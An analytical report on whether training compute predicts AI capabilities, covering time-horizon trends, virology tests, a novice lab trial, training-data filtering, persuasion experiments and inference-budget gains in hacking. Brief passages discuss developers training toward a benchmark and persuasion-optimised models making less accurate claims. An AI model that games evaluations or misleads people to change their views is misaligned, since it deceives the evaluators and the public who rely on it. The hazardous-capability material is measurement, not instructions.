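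When two quantities each grow exponentially at a steady rate, one predicts the other perfectly, whatever caused either trend. The number of branches in a coffee shop chain that had doubled in size every year since 2019 would predict METR's time horizons about as well as training compute does. More years of data wouldn't help show whether compute is the cause, because a longer period of steady growth only raises the correlation.

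The power law has the same weakness. Whitfill and colleagues derive it by assuming that effective compute determines the time horizon and combining this with the fact that both grew at constant rates, so those two series cannot also confirm the assumption. Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizons from general capability with an R² of 0.85, but this result has the same problem. Capability and time horizon both rise from year to year, so part of that accuracy would appear even if the two were only weakly related among models of the same date.

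One solution is to compare models released at the same time, as Whitfill and colleagues did with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size and training compute but share nearly the same methods, so the passage of time cannot explain why larger models do better. A single slope for both families accounted for 90.6% of the variation in log horizon within each family and benchmark. Correcting for how efficiently each model had divided its compute between size and training text raised the figure to 94.9%.

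This is the best evidence that compute itself lengthens the horizon, although Whitfill and colleagues do not regard it as decisive. They tested only two model families, and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They also measured Llama's horizons less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred Qwen's horizons from ordinary benchmark scores, so the Qwen result mainly shows that benchmark scores rise with compute.

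GPT-4.5 was trained with an unusually large amount of compute for its date, but it did not have an unusually long horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic released in the same month, had a horizon about twice as long. One case can't establish a general pattern, but it suggests that differences in training method can outweigh a large difference in pre-training compute. The Llama and Qwen results are consistent with this, because they show the effect of compute when the methods stay the same.

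### When one trend changes speed

If two trends have always moved together, we learn much more about their relationship when one speeds up. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. With γ at 0.5, that would require effective compute to grow 64-fold a year. Physical compute accounts for a factor of five, so better methods would have to supply a factor of about 13, compared with the 3.5 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated.

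Either methods are improving much faster than they were, or newer methods help more with long tasks than with other tasks. In the second case, γ is no longer constant and the time horizon has grown faster than general capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that a horizon measures capability in a sense tied to METR's suite of software tasks. It could therefore rise faster than skill at other long work.

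Targeted training could also have contributed. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of the measure, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the comparison, most of them security exercises and machine-learning work. Solving one or two more of these would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, and developers already train for such work because customers want it. The essay argues that the chart measures what developers focus on, so gains on it may not carry over to other work. It doesn't accuse them of aiming at the chart itself.

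Anthropic's recent progress is a clearer case of capabilities improving faster without faster scaling of training compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI's help with research.

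If METR is right, the model of Whitfill and colleagues leaves out an important input. It assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress in methods, so it doesn't account for AI systems that do part of the researchers' work. When Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the model in an appendix, the horizon can grow faster than compute alone would imply if labour grows faster than compute.

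Outsiders cannot properly check METR's attribution because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's finding also concerns general capability, so it doesn't show that the length of task Anthropic's models can finish alone grew at the same pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

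### The same growth rate at different levels

METR's main series covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons in other domains and reported similar exponential trends at different absolute lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Up to early 2026, AISI's cyber horizon doubled at nearly the same pace as METR's software horizon.

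A model's time horizons in two fields can grow at the same rate even if one is much longer than the other. Suppose a model can complete 16-hour programming tasks, but its horizon in another field is 50 times shorter, at about 19 minutes. If both double every four months, the second will take nearly two years to reach 16 hours. The one-number hypothesis allows such gaps, since each skill can have its own curve. But an evaluator who knows only the programming horizon would need to measure the other field at least once to work out its horizon.

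Models seem to be much worse at work that requires judgement, which makes it hard to train by reinforcement learning, than at programming. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR has found that even in software, models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

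Data from inside AI companies show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 update, reports that agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of this gap.

Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on general capability scores and METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might need only a tenth of the time. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

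He also argues that progress on real work is much slower than METR's trend, which would mean the growth rates differ as well as the levels. OpenAI's figures support this only at high reliability. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's curve to each month's two rates, placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubles every five months, close to METR's four. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the October curve is flatter.

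The 80% figures are rough extrapolations from only two points for each month, to tasks much shorter than the ones in the data. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to give better agents harder work. If the flattening is real, the growth of autonomy depends on how much failure the user can tolerate. Rapid growth in the 50% horizon benefits someone who can launch a hundred attempts and needs one to succeed much more than someone whose operation has to work the first time.

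## Do biological skill and persuasion follow training compute?

Hacking and software work happen on computers, where a program can often check whether a model has succeeded. In biology and persuasion, the harm depends on what people manage to do in a laboratory or come to believe, so researchers have run experiments with people as well as benchmarks. The experiments give some idea of whether high benchmark scores lead to real effects, and one estimates how much difference a tenfold increase in training compute makes.

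### From recalling facts to solving laboratory problems

Difficult biological work requires knowledge of the relevant facts, the ability to work out why an experiment has failed, and manual skill. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP measure only the knowledge, and in the 2024 data WMDP scores rose closely with training compute.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures troubleshooting. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped create it, says it tests practical laboratory knowledge, partly through images, and excludes overtly hazardous material. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 43.8% and beat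 94% of the experts on questions from their specialties.

A question can have several correct answers, and a model has to select all of them. This makes moderate differences in skill look large. Suppose each question had five statements and models judged each one independently. A model that judged 74% of the statements correctly would score 22%, and one that judged 85% correctly would score 44%.

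The table combines scores from TakeoverBench's web tracker of results on the test (*Biological weapons development*) with SecureBio's measurements of the two newest models. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | Release | VCT score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 28 |
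| o3 | April 2025 | 44 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored higher than every human expert who had taken the test.

The models' ranking doesn't follow pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with perhaps ten times the training compute of GPT-4, scored below o1 and nine points below o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Reasoning training seems to help more with this kind of troubleshooting than additional pre-training does, although GPT-4.5 nearly matched o1 on OpenAI's own virology questions.

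Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI, is a more extreme case. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, yet Reflection AI places Beam among the top models on the VCT's text-only questions. However, Reflection AI also ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 of NVIDIA's newest processors, which could have used more compute than pre-training did. Beam is therefore evidence against judging biological skill by pre-training compute, but not necessarily against judging it by effective compute.

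Small models can also reach the level at which developers add safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the family High for biological and chemical risk, including the cheaper Terra and Luna. However, a model that is cheap to run may still get much of its skill from a larger one through distillation.

Over several years, virology scores have clearly risen with general AI progress. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models and found that the best score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025. Progress has looked slower since then. The best score in the table rose by 10 points in the 14 months after o3, while AISI's early-2026 trend implies that cyber time horizons would grow about eightfold in that time. A percentage and a task length are not directly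 comparable, and the remaining virology questions may be unusually hard or have disputed answers. Still, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend in hacking, and its virology score shows no obvious sign of a similar jump.

Refusals make biology scores harder to compare than hacking scores. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on SecureBio's molecular biology test, but on those it answered, it did better than GPT-5.5, which was released almost a year later. Counting refusals as wrong answers understates what a model knows, but leaving them out can overstate it if the model refused the harder questions. SecureBio reduced the problem for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by testing them with OpenAI's external content filters off, though the models could still refuse on their own.

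### A laboratory trial with novices

A model that answers experts' questions well can still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices, using 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

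Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial found no sign that the models increased completion, but it was too small to rule out a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With nine successes in total, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to a model could have more than doubled a novice's chance of success or reduced it by about three quarters.

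Results on the individual tasks were slightly more positive. People with language models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but even that fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

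Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. However, they had not planned this analysis and ran it because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

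The participants could use o3, which had scored about twice as high as virologists on the VCT's written questions, but access to the models gave these novices no clear advantage at the bench. The way people used the models probably explains some of this gap. Two fifths of those with access never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over time, participants with access became less convinced that the models helped, while those without it became more convinced that the models would have helped.

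The trial used the leading models of mid-2025, so it provides limited evidence about current ones. At the start, participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, GPT-4.5 and similar models. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to help with most of the work. In one task, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, a weakness that better models and specialised software could reduce. Later users may also be more skilled at using models than the participants, who had four hours of training. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

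Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The existing trial cannot show how the benefit changes with training compute, because it compared people with and without models rather than people using weaker and stronger models. If better models raise the success rate, they could remove mistakes in planning and analysis fairly quickly but do much less to improve a novice's manual skills.

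### Removing the knowledge while keeping the compute

A more direct test of the link with compute is to train similar models with the same compute, but remove dangerous material from some models' training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens using about 3.14 × 10²² FLOP.

The filter worked in up to two stages. It first searched each document for about 6,000 terms common in papers on risky areas of biology. A document with at least two of these terms was then either removed immediately or passed to a small classifier, which judged from the whole text whether to remove it. The strictest version removed just over 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The version that used the most compute added 0.83% to the compute for the whole run, and a lighter one added 0.61%. The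 models with filtered text trained on some of the remaining documents more than once, to match the number of tokens used for the model with unfiltered text.

The table compares the unfiltered model with four versions that had different filters.

| Test | Unfiltered (%) | Filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choosing among listed answers | 43.0 | 34.0–36.8 |
| Hazardous biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4–26.8 |
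| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5–57.9 |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the biology tests. On the harder version, in which a model cannot compare the answers, the filtered models scored close to that. Their general scores were about the same as without filtering.

This is a clear exception to the one-number hypothesis. The models had almost the same compute and general ability, but only the unfiltered one scored much above chance on the hazardous subjects. In the earlier notation, the filter left the gain gᵢ at about 1 for general tests but reduced it to nearly 0 for hazardous biology, since a model that scores at chance does no better than an untrained one.

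The filtered models did better than chance when they could see all the listed answers, possibly because multiple-choice questions contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but weaker clues may have remained. Such clues also make the WMDP correlations a little less convincing, because larger models may be better at exploiting them.

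Even after O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, the models still knew less than the unfiltered one. However, the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the hazardous information needed to answer it. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore find some of the knowledge it lacks, at least where the information is public.

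The experiment also used small models. Training Grok 4 took roughly 16,000 times as much compute as training one of them, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from harmless biology. The experiment tested only knowledge, and filtering might do less to reduce troubleshooting skill, which depends partly on reasoning. Still, the results show that hazardous knowledge increases with compute only when the training text contains it. The close correlation between the two in 2024 probably arose because developers were training on similar collections of web pages and scientific papers.

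### Models that learn from biological sequences

Specialised biological models depend even more directly on their training data. They learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary writing, and researchers use them to predict how a protein will fold or to design a new one. A model trained on many viral sequences could learn to predict how viruses behave with far less compute than a chatbot needs, while a larger one trained on harmless organisms might not. This is why some rules set a lower compute threshold for biological models.

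*ViroBench* (2026) tests models of DNA and RNA on viral genomics. It includes one family with versions of 50, 100, 250 and 500 million parameters, which allows a rough check of whether size helps. The largest version did better than the smallest on only five of twelve scores, and only two scores rose with each increase in size. AIDO.RNA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from another family, beat the 500-million-parameter version on nine of the twelve, but the two models differ in more than size.

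This evidence is thin because the four models cover only a factor of ten in size, and the wide spread in their scores could hide a modest benefit. Size is also only part of training compute. But the results give no reason to expect that a threshold based on compute would rank these models by hazard.

General language models may make the distinction between the two kinds of model less useful. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. On average, its versions achieved 82% of the originals' performance. A chatbot that codes well can therefore give a user access to specialised tools, even if it has not learned from biological sequences. The user would still need suitable data to train a tool, so restricting the most sensitive data could remain effective even when the coding is easy.

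### What ten times the compute adds to persuasion

Persuasion also rises with training compute, but slowly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models in three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

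Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of compute by comparing 17 underlying models whose training compute differed by more than a factor of 10,000. They call this quantity effective compute, but for most of the open models it is 6ND, which is ordinary training compute.

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% interval: 1.07 to 2.13). If training compute grows fivefold a year, the effect would grow by only about 1.1 points a year.

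As with the Llama and Qwen time horizons, the effect of compute is clearer when the methods stay the same. Among open models that the researchers had given the same conversational training, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had finished training in their own ways, it added only 0.32 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.9.

OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although both probably had the same pre-training compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, at 10.5 points, and xAI's Grok 3, at 9.1, even though Grok 3 had an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o.

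### Training and prompts that make models more persuasive

Companies and campaigners can make models more persuasive without waiting for larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training open models specifically to persuade. In the first, they trained the models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This had no reliable effect on the models' persuasiveness.

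The second method used a reward model, which is trained to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This method added 2.32 points. It made Llama 3.1 8B about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had around 50 times as much training compute. The researchers describe the method as post-training, but much of the extra work happens during the conversation, so a count of training compute would miss it.

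Models were also 2.29 points more persuasive when prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence than when prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. Personal information about the listener added just 0.43 points, despite widespread concern that AI will tailor political messages to individuals.

At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, these improvements correspond to the following compute-equivalent gains.

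| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | 160 times |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Reward model, companies' own models | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Personal information | 0.43 | 1.9 times |

These multiples are approximate because small changes in the slope change them a lot. The 95% interval for the slope alone puts the first multiple between about 44 and 1,900. Even the low end is larger than the difference in compute between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

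The gains probably don't simply add up. The reward model helped companies' models much less than open ones, possibly because the companies' models gave more similar replies, so there was less to choose between. Likewise, a model that already uses plenty of evidence may gain little from an instruction to use it.

Most of the successful methods seem to work by adding information to the conversation. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A developer who optimised only for changing opinions could therefore produce a more misleading model without using much more compute.

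### Against expert human persuaders

Many of the same researchers later compared AI with unusually persuasive people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people conversed in writing with AI models or human persuaders. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses.

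The AI models beat every group: ordinary people by 8.2 points, the tournament's top performers by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. Many of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise with the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment that measured behaviour, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

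Hackenburg and colleagues found that this advantage depended on the speed and length of the AI's replies. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, it became 4.2 points less persuasive and lost its lead over the coached debaters.

At the rate from the 2025 experiments, a gain of 4.2 points would take more than 400 times as much training compute. This comparison is very rough because the two studies used different models and control groups. The restriction also changed both speed and length, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. All the conversations were in writing, which favors fast writers, and a skilled canvasser might do better in person. But the restriction did not change the models' training. A company could make a chatbot more persuasive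 just by allowing it to write longer replies, and a rule that required new tests only after an increase in effective compute would not cover that change.

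## How much can tools, fine-tuning and longer runs add after training?

Restricting how a chatbot writes can make it less persuasive, but developers and users can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools, better instructions, some specialised extra training or more time to work. Effective compute could count these additions as better methods, but a single figure would capture their effect only if they improved every skill by a similar amount.

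### Gains from tools, prompts and fine-tuning

Davidson and colleagues defined the compute-equivalent gain in 2023 and used it to compare fourteen ways of improving an already trained model. These include giving the model tools or better prompts, putting it in a scaffold, choosing the best of several answers, and improving the data for fine-tuning (further training on a relatively small set of examples).

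"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) uses published results, not new experiments, to estimate how much training compute each technique is worth. For most techniques, the estimate comes from a small model that used the technique and beat a larger model that did not. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute to train, the technique was worth more than 20 times the compute on that test.

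Toolformer is a model with about 6 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator, which took about 0.1% of the compute of the original training. Toolformer then beat a model trained with 7 times as much compute on question answering. It also beat GPT-3, which was trained with more than 20 times as much, on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. It did not improve significantly on translation, despite having a translator. Measured as an equivalent increase in training compute, the gain from fine-tuning therefore ranged from none to more than 20-fold, depending on the task.

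Other techniques cost little or nothing to add but make each answer more expensive:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 1 to over 20 | 0.1% | same |
| Web browser for answering questions | over 13 | 0.01% | same |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | over 22 | 0.04% | same |
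| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Agent scaffold that searches through possible solutions | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

The individual figures are rough. Toolformer and the models it beat came from different families, so some of its advantage may not have come from tools. People who invent a technique also tend to publish the tests on which it does well. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the step-by-step estimate with newer models, they found smaller gains.

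A large gain can also mean that extra training does little to raise scores on that test. Fine-tuning on scientific text and taking the most common of many answers had an estimated effect equivalent to using 1.2 million times the training compute on one mathematics test and 6 times on another. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausible. Their estimates assume that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, which probably isn't true over such a large range.

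For many scaffolds, no amount of extra training compute would match what the scaffold adds, because a language model without tools cannot run a program or connect to a network. Much of hacking requires such actions. Testers can still compare two scaffolds around the same model.

Later results also show that gains depend heavily on the task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that reasoning training was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in compute on some science and mathematics tests. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with scaffolds in which a group of agents works together. One kind of group did 80.9% better than a single agent on work that divides into parallel parts, but groups did 39% to 70% worse on tasks that need a long chain of reasoning.

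### Longer runs and hacking

The simplest way to get more from a finished model is to let it work for longer. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular tested how much this helps with hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

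Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) traces this pattern to individual tasks. Successful runs on the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the success rate on that task rises steeply once the budget reaches the required level. That level varies widely between tasks. If the levels are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget puts roughly the same number of new tasks within reach, and the average success rate rises smoothly.

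AISI then recalculated its cyber time horizons, which had assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the limit to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. If doubling a horizon takes about four times as much effective compute, as estimated earlier, this sevenfold increase is worth about 50 times the effective compute. The comparison is loose because the estimate came from software tasks, not hacking. The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours.

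Hacking ability also appeared to improve faster with the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the lower limit, as AISI had estimated, it doubles about every 2.9 months at the higher one, growing 17-fold a year instead of sixfold. These rates also imply that a year earlier, the same increase in budget would have multiplied the best models' horizon by about 2.4 instead of seven.

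A limit of 2.5 million tokens may have stopped models partway through work they were already able to finish, so it would be misleading to credit the extra tokens with all of this ability. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on a larger task. A person also needs more hours for a longer job, and needing them doesn't mean the person has become more skilled. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

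How quickly the required token budget grows with task length is still uncertain. For each of 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would need. It describes token use as roughly proportional to human time, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. But it also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. That is about a thousand times as many tokens for a task 60 times as long, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. AISI has not yet published its detailed analysis, so neither figure is a safe basis for setting a budget.

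The direction of the calculation may explain part of the mismatch. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses a different measure, finds that the time a task takes a person grows as the number of reasoning tokens to the power of 0.85. Inverting this relationship, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 15 times as many tokens.

### Where longer runs help, and where they don't

AISI's McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also tested other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models the same simple scaffold and far larger budgets than usual. When a run became too long for a model's memory, the software replaced the older part with a summary. Models could submit many answers, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

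The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from extending a run beyond the highest budget testers typically use. The last column shows the result of dividing the largest budget among ten separate attempts and counting the best one.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain from longer runs | Gain from ten attempts instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
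| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

Token budgets still matter in software, despite the small gains there. Testers already allow long runs on these benchmarks, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not show the most they could do. The FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems.

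HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold, yet ten separate attempts did much better than one. The second result is scored differently, by counting how many conversations reached a pass mark, but the two are compatible because the models could produce a better answer by starting again even though continuing for longer did not produce it. To benefit from ten attempts, a user would also have to know which answer was best. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only a model's first or last answer, HealthBench results fell more than on any other test, because models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

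### The value of being able to check

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program's tests or seeing whether an exploit gives access. The agent can then discard a failed attempt and try something else.

A simple model shows how much the quality of the check matters. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right. The agent keeps trying until an answer passes its check, which accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. With an unlimited budget and independent attempts, the probability that the final answer is right is

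p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt and retries until a check accepts its answer. If the check never accepts a wrong answer, the agent always succeeds eventually. If the check accepts one wrong answer in ten, the success rate cannot rise above about 34%, however long the agent works. If it accepts everything, the rate stays at 5%. With a weak check, longer runs therefore stop helping even when the model could find the right answer.

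McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this explanation by telling models whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback made no significant difference on FrontierMath or TerminalBench, possibly because models could already run code on those benchmarks and see many of their own mistakes.

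However, feedback didn't significantly help on HealthBench either, even though the models received a score for each answer. Poor checking therefore cannot fully explain the flat results. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the scaffold may not have suited the task, or the small model that graded the answers may have failed to detect improvements.

How easily results can be checked may affect the balance between attackers and defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared the effect of spending on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and BOTS v1, which tests defenders' investigative work. Success at hacking rose with the budget, though unevenly across models. On the defensive test, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement, and the best result came from a fairly cheap run. An attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, whereas an investigator may have several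 plausible accounts of an intrusion and no immediate way to tell which is true. However, one defensive test is too little to establish a general rule, and the two tests also differ in ways other than how easily answers can be checked.

A model probably can't check its work as well in biology or persuasion as it can in hacking. A laboratory result can take days to arrive, and a chatbot can tell whether an argument worked only from the listener's reply. But developers can sometimes build a substitute for these checks, like the reward model that chose among a chatbot's possible replies in the persuasion experiments. A more accurate reward model could make extra run-time compute more useful for persuasion without further training of the chatbot.

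### Can one number include both kinds of compute?

Effective compute counts training, while the budget counts tokens used during a task. One way to combine them is a weighted sum of their logarithms. With E for effective compute and T for the number of tokens, the score on skill i would be

scoreᵢ = fᵢ(aᵢ log E + bᵢ log T)

The weights aᵢ and bᵢ measure how much the skill benefits from training and from longer runs. Dividing by aᵢ turns the sum into a single quantity:

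combined effective compute for skill i = E × T^(bᵢ/aᵢ)

Using ten times as many tokens is equivalent to having ten times the effective compute if the ratio bᵢ/aᵢ is 1, and adds nothing if the ratio is 0. A single number can describe every skill only if all skills have the same ratio.

The published results imply very different ratios. AISI's 20-fold budget increase lengthened the cyber horizon about as much as 50 times the effective compute would have, a ratio of about 1.3 (log 50 / log 20). On HealthBench, the ratio for longer runs is close to 0.

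For graduate-level science questions, Ruiloba Portilla compared groups of models whose training compute differed by a factor of 10. He writes that the models with less training needed about 25 times as many tokens to reach the same score, but the token counts he gives, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14. Depending on which is right, the ratio is 0.7 or 0.9. These calculations give the following values for a 20-fold increase in the token budget:

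| Skill | Ratio bᵢ/aᵢ | A 20-fold budget is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (AISI's time horizon) | 1.3 | about 50 times the effective compute |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.7–0.9 | 8–13 times |
| Medical conversations (one long run) | about 0 | no increase |

The values are rough, and the science figure uses ordinary training compute, so it also reflects differences in the models' methods. But even large errors would probably not make the hacking and medical ratios equal. Training can teach a model facts and techniques it would not discover by thinking longer. Extra tokens let it combine what it knows, test ideas and recover from mistakes. A skill that depends on trial and error should therefore have a high ratio, and one that depends mostly on recall should have a low ratio unless the model can look things up.

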